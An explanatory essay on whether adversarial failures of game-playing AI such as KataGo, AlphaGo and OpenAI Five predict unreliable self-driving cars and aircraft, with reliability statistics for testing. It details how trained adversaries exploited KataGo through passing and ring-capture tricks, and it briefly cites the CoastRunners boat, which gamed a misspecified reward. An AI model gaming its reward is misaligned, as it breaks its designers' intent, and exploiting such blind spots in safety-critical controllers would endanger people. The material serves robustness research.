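# Do the failures of game-playing AI predict unreliable self-driving cars and aircraft?

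## Learned controllers and how their reliability is measured

A learned controller chooses actions by a rule it acquired from training on data or experience, whereas an ordinary controller follows a rule that an engineer wrote by hand. Learned controllers play many board games and video games better than any human, and engineers now train systems in similar ways to drive cars and fly aircraft. Some of the game players turned out to have serious flaws. KataGo, for example, plays the board game Go at a superhuman level but has lost to opponents that play it badly. Whether such failures are a reason to distrust a car or an aircraft with a similarly trained controller depends partly on how these controllers learn and partly on how their reliability is measured. Reliability has a specific meaning on a road or in the air, and it takes a surprising amount of driving or flying to demonstrate.

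### A car that keeps its lane

A controller's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. For example, a car that only has to stay in the middle of its lane might measure its distance from the lane's centre, the angle between its nose and the road, its speed and the curve ahead ten times a second. Its policy turns those measurements into a steering angle. An engineer could write a passable policy in a single line (steer back towards the centre, harder the further off you are). In a learned controller, the policy is usually a neural network, a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers.

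One method is to record people driving and adjust the network until its steering matches theirs. This works well in the situations the recordings contain. But people seldom drift onto the lane marking, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. After a small error, the car can end up in a position no recorded driver was in, where the network can make a larger error and steer off the road.

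Reinforcement learning trains the policy without examples, by trial and error, to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. The reward might be one point for every metre inside the lane and minus a thousand for leaving it. At first the network steers more or less at random. Over millions of attempts, the training program makes the choices that led to more reward more likely. Because these attempts would be dangerous on a real road, they usually take place in a simulator, a program that computes how the car and the road would behave. Simulated tyres never grip wet leaves exactly as real ones do, and engineers call differences of this kind the simulation gap.

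A simulator with traffic also needs other drivers. In self-play, these are copies of the policy being trained, so they improve as it does. Engineers don't have to design good opponents, and the method produced the strongest Go programs. Its weakness is that the policy trains only on the situations its copies tend to create, so it gets no practice with a driver who does something no copy would do.

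That is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a controller trained on and those it meets in use. Other examples are snow and roadworks where yellow lines cross the white ones. The network still produces a steering angle for the unfamiliar input, with no sign that it is a guess. Designers therefore put protections around the policy. A fallback is what the system does when it cannot continue normally, such as stopping on the shoulder or handing the wheel to a person. A runtime monitor is a separate, usually simpler system that watches the controller and overrides it when it is about to exceed a limit. For the lane-keeping car, it could be a few lines of code that calculate the time until a wheel crosses the marking and brake if it is less than one second.

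### The existence of a failure and its rate

Suppose a self-driving car steers into the barrier whenever low sun, a wet surface and a strip of fresh tar coincide, and suppose it meets that combination once in 500 million miles. Its average-case performance, meaning how well it does over the situations it ordinarily meets, is excellent, but its worst-case performance, meaning how badly it can do in any situation that someone or something could bring about, is a crash. If somebody discovers the flaw and lays tar on that road on wet evenings, the failure rate there jumps, even though the network hasn't changed. A person or trained program that searches for such situations is called an adversary.

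Engineers who assess safety-critical software had recognized this distinction by 1993. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli point out that software fails because of flaws present from the start, not because it wears out, and that its inputs determine when those flaws cause failures. A program's failure rate therefore depends on both the program and its environment. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

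A deliberate search might quickly find a fault that ordinary use would hardly ever expose. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A lost game of Go therefore proves that a failure exists, but not how often it would happen per game against ordinary opponents. A clean driving record cannot rule out a situation in which the car would fail disastrously, even though it bounds the failure rate per mile on the roads where the car drove.

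### Two yardsticks

Self-driving cars are usually compared with the death rate on American roads, where people do nearly all the driving. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, estimates in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) that there were 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, or one in about 91 million miles, down from 1.19 per 100 million in 2024. The rate for the first half of 2026 was 1.02, according to agency figures that Fox 32 Chicago reported in *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026). The full-year 2025 rate is a fairer comparison because the rate tends to be lower in winter and spring. In 2014, for example, NHTSA's quarterly table shows it rising from 0.99 in the first quarter to 1.17 in the last.

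Aviation uses a design target instead of a historical average. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for makers of large passenger aircraft, defines a "catastrophic" failure condition as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each such condition must have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less, and no single failure may cause it. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this figure comes from dividing a goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours, from all of an aircraft's systems together, among an assumed total of about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at this rate, a given failure of this kind has roughly a one in ten chance of happening at least once in a fleet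 of 1,000 aircraft over a 30-year life.

The two numbers measure different things, so their ratio does not show how many times stricter the standard for flying is. The road figure covers deaths from every cause, including drunk driving. The aviation figure covers one way in which equipment can fail, and the FAA says its values are not forecasts or goals for accident rates. The values date from the Concorde programme, and the agency has kept them because the aircraft built under them have been acceptably safe.

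### How much failure-free operation supports a claim

Let F be the chance of a failure in any one mile, and treat the miles as independent. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ, which for small F is very nearly e^(−Fn). When Fn equals 3, this comes to about 0.05. A car with a failure rate of F or worse therefore has at most a 5% chance of getting through 3/F miles cleanly, and a tester who has seen that many clean miles can claim, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below F. (The confidence attaches to the method. A car that passes does not thereby have a 95% chance of being safe; that would also depend on what one had reason to believe about it beforehand.)

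Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. They used the 2013 death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, which is close enough to the current rate that their results still hold. The last row of the table applies the same formula to the aviation target.

| Event | Benchmark rate | Failure-free operation needed (95% confidence) | Time needed |
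| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years for 100 cars |
| Reported road injury | 77 per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 2 months for 100 cars |
| Reported road crash | 190 per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles | 1 month for 100 cars |
| Catastrophic aircraft failure condition | 1 per billion flight hours | 3 billion flight hours | About 340 years for 1,000 aircraft |

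Kalra and Paddock assume that the cars drive day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, and the last row assumes that the aircraft fly continuously. A modest fleet can provide some evidence about injuries within months, much sooner than about deaths. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compares its injury and airbag crashes with those of human drivers.

These figures are minimums because they assume a perfect record. A single death during the test raises the requirement from 3/F to about 4.7/F, or 435 million miles. A perfect record also gives only an upper limit on the death rate, and measuring the rate itself takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, over 8.8 billion miles, to estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%. Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance that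 the test detects the difference, would take 11 billion miles.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper from the engineering society SAE, objects that estimates in the billions of miles use the Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection is sound when a car is far safer than human drivers. For a car with half the human death rate, Kalra and Paddock's simplest comparison formula implies a test with fewer than three expected deaths, too few for a bell curve to describe. The objection barely affects the examples above, which involve dozens of deaths, and it doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, because the calculation for a record with no deaths doesn't use the Gaussian.

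### Why testing alone falls short

Butler and Finelli used "ultrareliability" for failure rates below one per 10 million hours, and argued that no practical amount of testing can establish it. Their example is a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A test of one copy would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, on average before the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

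Testers can debug a program by running it until it fails, repairing it and running it again, then forecast its reliability from the lengthening gaps between failures. This still requires very long tests, because frequent faults appear first and rare ones remain. Butler and Finelli tried the method on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over the first six repairs. Extending the trend, they found that the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and that the 23rd bug would take 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in a military-style command and control system, where nearly twelve times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long.

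Littlewood and Strigini also analysed how confident an observer can be in a system after watching it run for a time t₀ without a failure. On their analysis, if the observer starts with no opinion about the system, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). It therefore has an even chance of running for another t₀, and a 95% chance of running for another t₀/19. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion more hours without a failure must already have seen a billion. Greater confidence requires starting with strong evidence from another source, such as a proof, a simple design or a long history with nearly identical products. In 1993 they thought that none of these was strong enough for complex software.

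This applies less to cars than to aircraft, as the table suggests. At 25 miles per hour, one death in 91 million miles is one in about 3.6 million hours, just short of Butler and Finelli's ultrareliable range. Kalra and Paddock called the task impossible for a fleet of 100 cars that had to finish testing before going on sale. A fleet of 3,000 cars at the same pace would cover 275 million miles in five months, but in public use, so the evidence would arrive after the decision to release them.

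When a failure rate is too low for any fleet to demonstrate, the remaining hope is to combine two systems that can be tested separately. For example, a controller might do something dangerous once in 100,000 hours, and a runtime monitor might miss one dangerous situation in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, the combination fails once in a billion hours, and testers could check each system separately, using about 300,000 failure-free hours for the controller and 30,000 staged emergencies for the monitor. Littlewood and Strigini favour this kind of design, with safety monitors as independent as possible of the main controls.

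This works only if the controller and its monitor fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than chance would predict, because some inputs are hard and an input that makes one version fail is likely to make another fail. Likewise, a camera blinded by the sun will mislead both a controller and a monitor that depend on it. Testing cannot settle whether joint failures are rare enough, because showing that they happen less than once in a billion hours takes as long as testing the whole system.

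### What a software update does to the count

These calculations all apply to one fixed version of the software. Strictly, an update resets the count of failure-free miles to zero, because an earlier version drove those miles. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault of any severity, and that the way to gain confidence in the repair is to run the new version for a long time without failure. They report that in some large systems with long histories of repairs, the next repair was about as likely to make the system worse as better.

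Retraining a neural network can make the problem harder to contain. A programmer who corrects one line of code can point to that line, but retraining may change most of the numbers in the network at once, so a car that gets better at driving on snow could in principle get worse at roundabouts.

Resetting the mileage count to zero after a software change is probably too strict when the change is small and engineers can show what it leaves unaffected. The old record then supplies some of the prior confidence that Littlewood and Strigini's analysis requires, but nobody has a general method for working out how much. Counting only the current version's miles gives the minimum evidence for its safety. If a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death but divides them equally among five software versions, each version has driven 55 million miles. On that record alone, the company can claim only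 that its current version's death rate is below about 5.5 per 100 million miles, which is five times the human rate.

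## Go: how a superhuman program was beaten by weak play

Go players have used KataGo as a practice partner and analysis tool since 2019, and in 2022 it was the strongest Go program anyone could download. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an adversary trained to beat KataGo, which won 97.3% of its games against it at a superhuman setting. The adversary plays so badly that amateurs beat it, but it wins against KataGo by exploiting blind spots that, to the researchers' knowledge, nobody had exploited in three years of public use. Later repairs made KataGo harder to beat, but new adversaries still beat it.

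### The game and the search

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. Players call such a group alive, and they call a group dead if it can't avoid capture. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the rules of these experiments, each side then scores one point for each of its stones and for each empty point that only its stones surround.

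KataGo, developed by David Wu, learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is about as strong as a weak professional when it plays from the move probabilities alone.

Normally it also looks ahead, using a search procedure that programmers wrote by hand. The search builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. It starts at the current board, follows moves down the tree until it arrives at a position it hasn't examined, runs the network there, and adds the resulting estimate to the averages for the moves that led to it. One such trip is a visit. On KataGo's own turns, the search follows the move c for which this sum is largest:

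V(c) + α · P(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

Here V(c) is the average estimate over the positions examined beyond move c, and P(c) is the probability the network assigns to that move. N is the number of positions in the tree from this point on, n(c) is the number beyond c, and α is a constant. V(c) directs the search towards moves that have looked good so far, while the other term directs it towards moves that the network suggests but the search has examined little. When the search ends, KataGo usually plays the move it has examined most.

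More visits make KataGo stronger. Wang and colleagues estimate that it overtakes the best humans at roughly 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, its rating is more than 600 points above the top human player's, enough to win about 97 games in 100. At 10 million visits, a move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

However, more search doesn't always correct the network's mistakes, because all the estimates come from the same network. If the network misjudges a position, it will often misjudge the positions a few moves later in the same way, and extra visits then just average in the same mistake. The search exposes the mistake only when a visit reaches the point where the stones are captured.

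### An opponent trained for one victim

Wang and colleagues kept KataGo frozen, so it learned nothing during the attack. They assumed an attacker could run a copy of its network on any position but couldn't read the numbers inside, like someone who had bought a commercial Go program. Their adversary was a network with about one million adjustable numbers, compared with KataGo's 47 million, and it started from random settings.

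The adversary learned much as KataGo had, but by playing against KataGo instead of copies of itself. It trained only on its own moves because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it.

The adversary also needed a modified search. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent chooses moves as the program itself would, but the adversary's search drew the opponent's replies from KataGo's network, so it could plan traps. Suppose a move loses at once to the correct reply, but KataGo's network gives that reply a probability of only 2%. An ordinary search would discard the move as a blunder, whereas the adversary's search would rate it highly. The model of KataGo was imperfect because it left out KataGo's own look-ahead, which would have taken too much computation to simulate at every step.

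A randomly initialized network loses almost every game against KataGo, so it has few wins to learn from. The team therefore trained the adversary against gradually stronger victims. They could do this because the KataGo project publishes networks from all stages of its training. The adversary started against an early network and moved on to a later one whenever it won more than half its games. In the longest training run, it reached the strongest network playing without search. The team then let KataGo search with 2 visits per move, then 4, then 8, and eventually 131,072. In these stages the adversary had to win 75% of its games to advance.

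### The passing trick

A short training run, which used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's own, produced an adversary that won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. The adversary takes one corner of the board and scatters a few stones, which a human would regard as dead, over the large area that KataGo controls. KataGo's network puts its chance of winning above 99.5%, and KataGo passes. The adversary passes too, which ends the game, and the computer counts the board as it stands. The adversary scores its corner, while KataGo gets nothing for most of the empty points in its area because the scattered stones also border them. In a sample of 250 games, the network predicted after KataGo's last move that it would win by about 135 points on average, when KataGo was one move away from losing by about 86.

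Some Go players thought this proved very little, because two humans would agree to remove the dead stones before counting, and KataGo would then win. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off KataGo's options for human-style scoring, and that it lost under rules it had trained on. Wu estimates that much the same rules applied in between a few per cent and 20% of its training games.

The reply is convincing about the rules, but the trick is still a weak attack because it works only when KataGo searches very little. With so little search, KataGo is not yet superhuman. At 16 visits per move, KataGo won more than nine games in ten, even against a version of the adversary that modelled its search exactly, and at 32 visits the trick stopped working.

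The team then wrote a patch by hand that forbids KataGo to pass unless its only remaining moves are inside territory the opponent cannot take. The passing adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched program. But the patch also introduced a new fault, a risk of repairs that Littlewood and Strigini had warned about. In some Go standoffs, whoever plays next loses stones, so the right move is to pass, but the patch forbids it. Another adversary, which started from an early KataGo network, learned to set up these standoffs. It beat the patched program but lost to the original.

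### Capturing a ring

When Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on patched KataGo, they got an adversary with a different and much stronger strategy. Early in the game, this cyclic adversary places a small group that looks dead by normal standards in one quarter of the board. Elsewhere it plays unambitious moves near the edges and leaves the centre to KataGo. KataGo surrounds the small group with stones that join into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or more, the adversary builds a wall around the ring. It then fills the ring's liberties, captures it, and wins despite having been far behind.

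A person could easily prevent this, for example by capturing the small group inside the ring in time. In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found. For most of such a game, KataGo's network typically put its chance of winning above 99%. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. A monitor that relied on this estimate would have raised the alarm too late.

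The cyclic adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. It also beat the original program, so the patch did not cause the weakness. Against the original, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, 82% at one million visits and 72% at 10 million. The adversary used 600 visits per move. The win rates at one million and 10 million visits come from 50 games each, so the true rate at 10 million could plausibly be from the high fifties to the low eighties.

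KataGo became harder to beat as it searched more. The team took ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had made the move that lost its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But the adversary had also trained against deep search, and its traps had become harder to detect. In a sample of its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, the decisive mistake came about 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 moves in games with much less search. When the team gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost at one million visits, it chose a losing move in all five.

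Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6%, won 94% of its games against patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. Beating KataGo by training a stronger Go program would presumably have taken far more computing.

### Amateurs, experts and other programs

The adversary is weak at ordinary Go. A novice on the team beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team also put it on a public Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games in a month and earned a beginner's rank. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats every human in normal play, and ordinary amateurs beat the adversary. Rating systems are built on the assumption that such cycles don't happen, or at least not on this scale. A superhuman rating therefore helps predict results against opponents like those in the rating games, but it is little help in predicting results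 against an opponent trained on the rated player's mistakes.

Other superhuman Go programs share the flaw. Without further training, the cyclic adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs, and the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than its actual opponent's.

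People were better at using the attack against other programs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program set up by someone outside the team. It was the strongest program on the public server at the time. Pelrine even beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start, a lead that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and other players have since used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo and several other leading programs.

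A commenter on *Go has been un-solved*, a forum post about these results, objected that it was misleading to say humans had beaten the strongest Go programs, since an expensive training run had found the strategy for them. That is a fair description of how the flaw was found. But the expense offers limited reassurance to anyone who has to rely on a program, because after one search had found the strategy, a person could use it for free against programs that had not been part of the search.

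### Three defences

Wu began to repair KataGo within weeks. He spent several hours selecting and adding positions based on the adversary's games, and from December 2022 about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from these positions. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against the latest network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, using about half as much compute as in its first training. It won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits per move, again by capturing rings.

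A group with several of the same members made a more systematic attempt. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, set out to find a Go program that would not make losing blunders that people easily avoid, and that nobody could train an adversary to beat cheaply. They tested three defences, and trained new adversaries against each. The table shows the main results. The cost column compares an adversary's whole training, including that of any earlier adversary it started from, with the training of the program it attacked. (For the original attack this comes to 10%, not 14%, because Tseng and colleagues made a higher estimate of what KataGo's training had cost.)

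| Program under attack | Adversary | Adversary's relative training cost | Wins with less search | Wins with more search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, December 2023, with attack positions | Gift | 6% | 91% at 512 | Steep fall above 1,024 |
| KataGo, December 2023, with attack positions | New cyclic | 13% | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
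| KataGo, May 2024, with more attack positions | New cyclic | 9% | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth-round cyclic | 26% | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Independently trained cyclic | 5% | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |
| Transformer network | New cyclic | 467% | – | 78% at 65,536 |

**Training on attack positions** was Wu's own method, and by December 2023 it had been running for a year. One new adversary beat that month's network with another ring attack. Another used a new one, which the team called the gift attack, where KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. Normally KataGo could take a stone straight back, but the adversary arranges the stones so that doing so would recreate an earlier board position, which the rules of Go forbid. One of the adversary's dead groups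 then comes back to life.

Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in early 2024. By May, the ring attack's success rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which captured larger, more oblong rings and won 75% of its games against the May network at 4,096 visits. It started from an earlier adversary, and its additional training used less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo.

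**Nine rounds of attack and defence.** In each round, the team trained KataGo, with 18% of its games against the latest adversary, until its results stopped improving. They then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. With 256 visits per move, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against each adversary it practised on, and it kept beating the older ones. But it rarely reached 100%, even against opponents with a strategy this poor. The ninth adversary, which KataGo hadn't practised against, won 42% of its games when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move.

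The team also trained two adversaries without using any of KataGo's intermediate versions. Both did well at 512 visits, but at 4,096 one won only 4% of its games and the other 5%. This is the best evidence that the defence achieved something. The gain may not last, because this kind of training can stall for a long time and then suddenly succeed, as the original adversary's did, and the ninth-round adversary could still win against deep search. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so the supply of new attacks limited how much KataGo could learn. The extra training made the program slightly weaker at ordinary Go, by about 107 rating points, though it was still far better than any human.

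KataGo and the other programs that fell to ring attacks probably all used convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring points. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each layer can combine information from anywhere on the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to play Go by self-play and estimated that it was about as strong as the best humans at 65,536 search visits per move. It won two of three games against professionals. An adversary using ring attacks beat it in 78% of games at that setting, and even the original adversary, which had not been trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games at 512 visits.

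Tseng and colleagues tested this defence least thoroughly. Their transformer had only about 1/40 of the training of KataGo's June 2022 network, which is why the adversary's training looks so large by comparison in the table, and they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. KataGo's official training has since moved to transformers too, and in September 2026 its project site reported that training with the new models appeared fast and healthy. The newest official network that the team attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates can't be applied to the current ones. Their experiment gives some reason to doubt that the new design removes the flaw by itself, but the official networks come from a far larger training run, to which Wu had added attack positions that the experimental transformer never saw.

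Pelrine could also reproduce several of the newer attacks by hand. The large-ring strategy beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt. The attack on the transformer was the easiest to carry out, and it won at 65,536 visits. The gift attack worked only against KataGo with a single visit per move. It requires KataGo to search just enough to offer the stones but too little to find the consequences, which is hard for a person to arrange.

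### Why self-play left the gap

Wu's explanation, given in the discussion under *Go has been un-solved*, starts from how a convolutional network could count liberties. Information moves only one step per layer, so each stone in a group can pass its neighbour a running total of the liberties found so far in its direction. The totals are right in a group shaped like a chain or a tree, because every path ends, but in a ring they can keep going round, and the network may count the same liberties two or three times.

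Suppose a ring has five liberties and the wall around it has eight. The two groups are racing to capture each other, and the ring will normally lose because it has fewer liberties. If the network counts each of the ring's liberties twice, it gets ten against eight, so the ring looks safe and KataGo plays elsewhere.

Wu was over 70% confident that this is broadly right. The best support for it is that the misjudgement usually disappears when the ring is broken and the rest of the fight stays much the same. Wang and colleagues broke the ring by swapping or moving a single stone, and found that the difference inside the network was mainly in a few of the 256 channels of one layer. Training on attack positions had altered the same channels.

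The transformer makes the same kind of mistake, even though it doesn't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. Tseng and colleagues constructed a position on a small 11-by-11 board that Black should win. At 512 visits, their transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. After they swapped one stone to break the ring, the figure was 1.7%, which is about right. Either the transformer learned a similar shortcut in another way, or the counting explanation is incomplete.

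The other half of Wu's explanation concerns the training data, and the transformer result doesn't bear on it. He estimated that large rings that aren't already safe for other reasons probably arise in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games. Among top professionals, a notable case appears only every few years. A counting method that fails only on such rings is therefore right almost all the time, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a harder one. The effect of adding attack positions to the training is consistent with this. Wu started a few tenths of a percent of self-play games from rings, and within two months he saw a dramatic change in the network's predictions for many of them.

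Self-play helps keep the rings rare. Both players are copies of the same network, so if one overrates a ring, the other does too. Neither tends to attack it, and the training games don't expose its weakness. Tseng and colleagues found the flaw in a transformer too, and they consider this lack of variety in opponents a likely cause. In theory, idealized forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training evidently hasn't. Training against a varied population of opponents might do better. Tseng and colleagues recommend trying such methods but didn't test any.

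Lack of variety would also explain why the repairs have carried over so poorly from one ring attack to the next. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the team's post about the defences, Wu pointed out that there are many kinds of ring. A ring can be large or small and have a big eye, a small one or none. The group inside can be alive, dead or undecided, and every group involved can have a different number of liberties. These combinations multiply much as they do in ordinary fights, which professionals spend their lives studying. Self-play explores the ordinary fights but hardly ever the rings. An adversary needs only one or two combinations that work and gains little by finding more, so training on its games fixes the program's play against those combinations but not the others.

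The gift attack has a different source but also seems to involve rarity. Wu found that the network's predictions in those positions stayed the same whichever repetition rule he chose. The rule almost never changes which move is best, and the same arrangement of stones is usually harmless in real games, so he suspects that the network learned to ignore the rule there.

### A flaw that ordinary games hardly show

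Wu's estimate implies that KataGo would lose fewer than one ordinary game in 1,000 because of a vulnerable ring, even if it lost every game in which one appeared. Against the cyclic adversary at 4,096 visits, it lost 973 of 1,000 games.

The misjudgement was already partly known. In a thread on a Go players' forum, *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu wrote that he had tested Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo a couple of years earlier and found that both had great trouble with rings. He wrote that the new adversary was the first program built to aim for such positions. Wang and colleagues hadn't heard of the weakness before their adversary found it, and nobody knew that an opponent could create such positions in nearly every game. They conclude that trained adversaries may be an important tool for finding flaws that years of public use don't expose, and warn that similar failures in autonomous vehicles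 could have dire consequences.

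## Other games: failures in ordinary play and under changed conditions

Exposing KataGo's flaw took an opponent trained to do so, but other game-playing programs have failed without one. AlphaGo lost a match game to a human champion, and a boat-racing program failed with nobody working against it because its designers had rewarded the wrong thing. Such failures differ in what creates the situation where the program fails, how often that situation arises, and whether more training fixes the failure. Most of the systems in the table are now several years old, though some of the tests are recent.

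| Kind of failure | Example | What produced the bad situation | How often it happened | Effect of more training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In a normal match | AlphaGo, 2016 | A strong, unexpected move by a champion | 1 loss in 5 games | Fixed that position |
| Under mass probing | OpenAI Five, 2019 | Thousands of human teams | 42 losses in 7,257 games | Unknown |
| After a small change to the game | Atari agents, tested in 2025 | Researchers who recoloured or simplified games | Large drops in most of 15 selected games | Not tested |
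| Wrong objective | CoastRunners boat, 2016 | The designers' choice of reward | Constantly | No help without a new reward |
| Odd opponent | Simulated wrestlers and goalkeepers, 2020 | A trained adversary | Most matches, in the best attacks | Stopped one adversary but not the next |

### One unexpected move

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program built by Google DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a professional with 18 world titles. According to the match log kept by DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), it won the first three and held a strong position for the first half of the fourth. Then, at move 78, Lee placed a stone in the middle of the board. Google reported that AlphaGo's data gave a 1 in 10,000 chance that anyone would play there. (That is an estimate of how likely the move was, not of who would win.)

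AlphaGo replied with a mistake. Its value network, which estimates the chance of winning, still gave a figure of about 70%, according to a tweet by Hassabis quoted by NPR (2016). The estimate fell sharply only at move 87, four of AlphaGo's turns later, and AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves.

Aja Huang of DeepMind suggested two possible causes in a talk that June, according to notes in wineandgolover's forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*. The right answer may have been too deep in the search tree to find, or the value network may have trained on too few similar positions. Huang said the latest version played the position correctly, and the note-taker gathered that the team had mostly just trained it more.

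That fixed one position. beSUCCESS reported that David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, had warned after the game that it was hard to know when and where "holes" in the program's knowledge would occur. Silver later argued, in *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength*, that more reinforcement learning is the way to correct a system's "delusions". This seems right for positions that come up in self-play, but the rings that adversaries exploited hardly ever came up in KataGo's self-play.

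The match is poor evidence of how often AlphaGo would fail. If the games were independent, one loss in five is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true loss rate from under 1% to about 70%. A commentator in Hassabis's log thought AlphaGo made a similar mistake in the fifth game, which it won, so counting losses could also miss some errors. But Lee won by playing brilliantly, and nothing in the game suggests that an amateur could have done the same.

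### Thousands of players looking for a weakness

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. In 2017 the AI company OpenAI trained a bot for a one-on-one version, and it beat several top professionals, one of them 10–0. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that visitors to a tournament found three kinds of exploit in more than 1,000 games against the bot, which they tried to win by any means possible. In one, the player lured wave after wave of the bot's computer-controlled foot soldiers into a chase, until dozens were following the player around the map and the bot's tower slowly fell.

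A professional had already beaten an earlier version of the bot by buying a particular item unusually early, and OpenAI had responded by adding that purchase to the bot's training. OpenAI expected similar fixes to work for the new exploits, but its next project was the five-player game, for which it wanted a system that could handle situations the system had not encountered before.

OpenAI Five learned by self-play, playing a fifth of its games against older versions of itself, and the training program varied the characters and their equipment. On 13 April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0, though with only 17 of the game's 117 characters available. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days to find out how exploitable it was (OpenAI, 2019).

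Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. In 3,140 of those wins, the human team abandoned the game. OpenAI Five lost 0.6% of all games and about 1% of those played to the end. The 1% is an upper figure for its loss rate, because many of the teams that abandoned games were losing.

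The losses were also unevenly spread. It took 459 games for a human team to win, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, and only 29 teams did. One team won ten times, nearly a quarter of the human victories. ONE Esports attributes that team's success to split-pushing, in which players spread out and attack several parts of the map at once. Berner and colleagues note that OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group battles, which may be why the tactic worked.

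Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, concluded that nobody had found the easy exploits that hand-programmed bots suffer from, and that this made him more confident future systems could be made robust. The first conclusion is fair, since even the successful teams had to play well. The second is weaker, because four days of human effort is a much gentler test than a trained adversary, as KataGo's history shows. OpenAI later trained a fresh version that won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five, but that result doesn't show how it would fare against humans who split-push.

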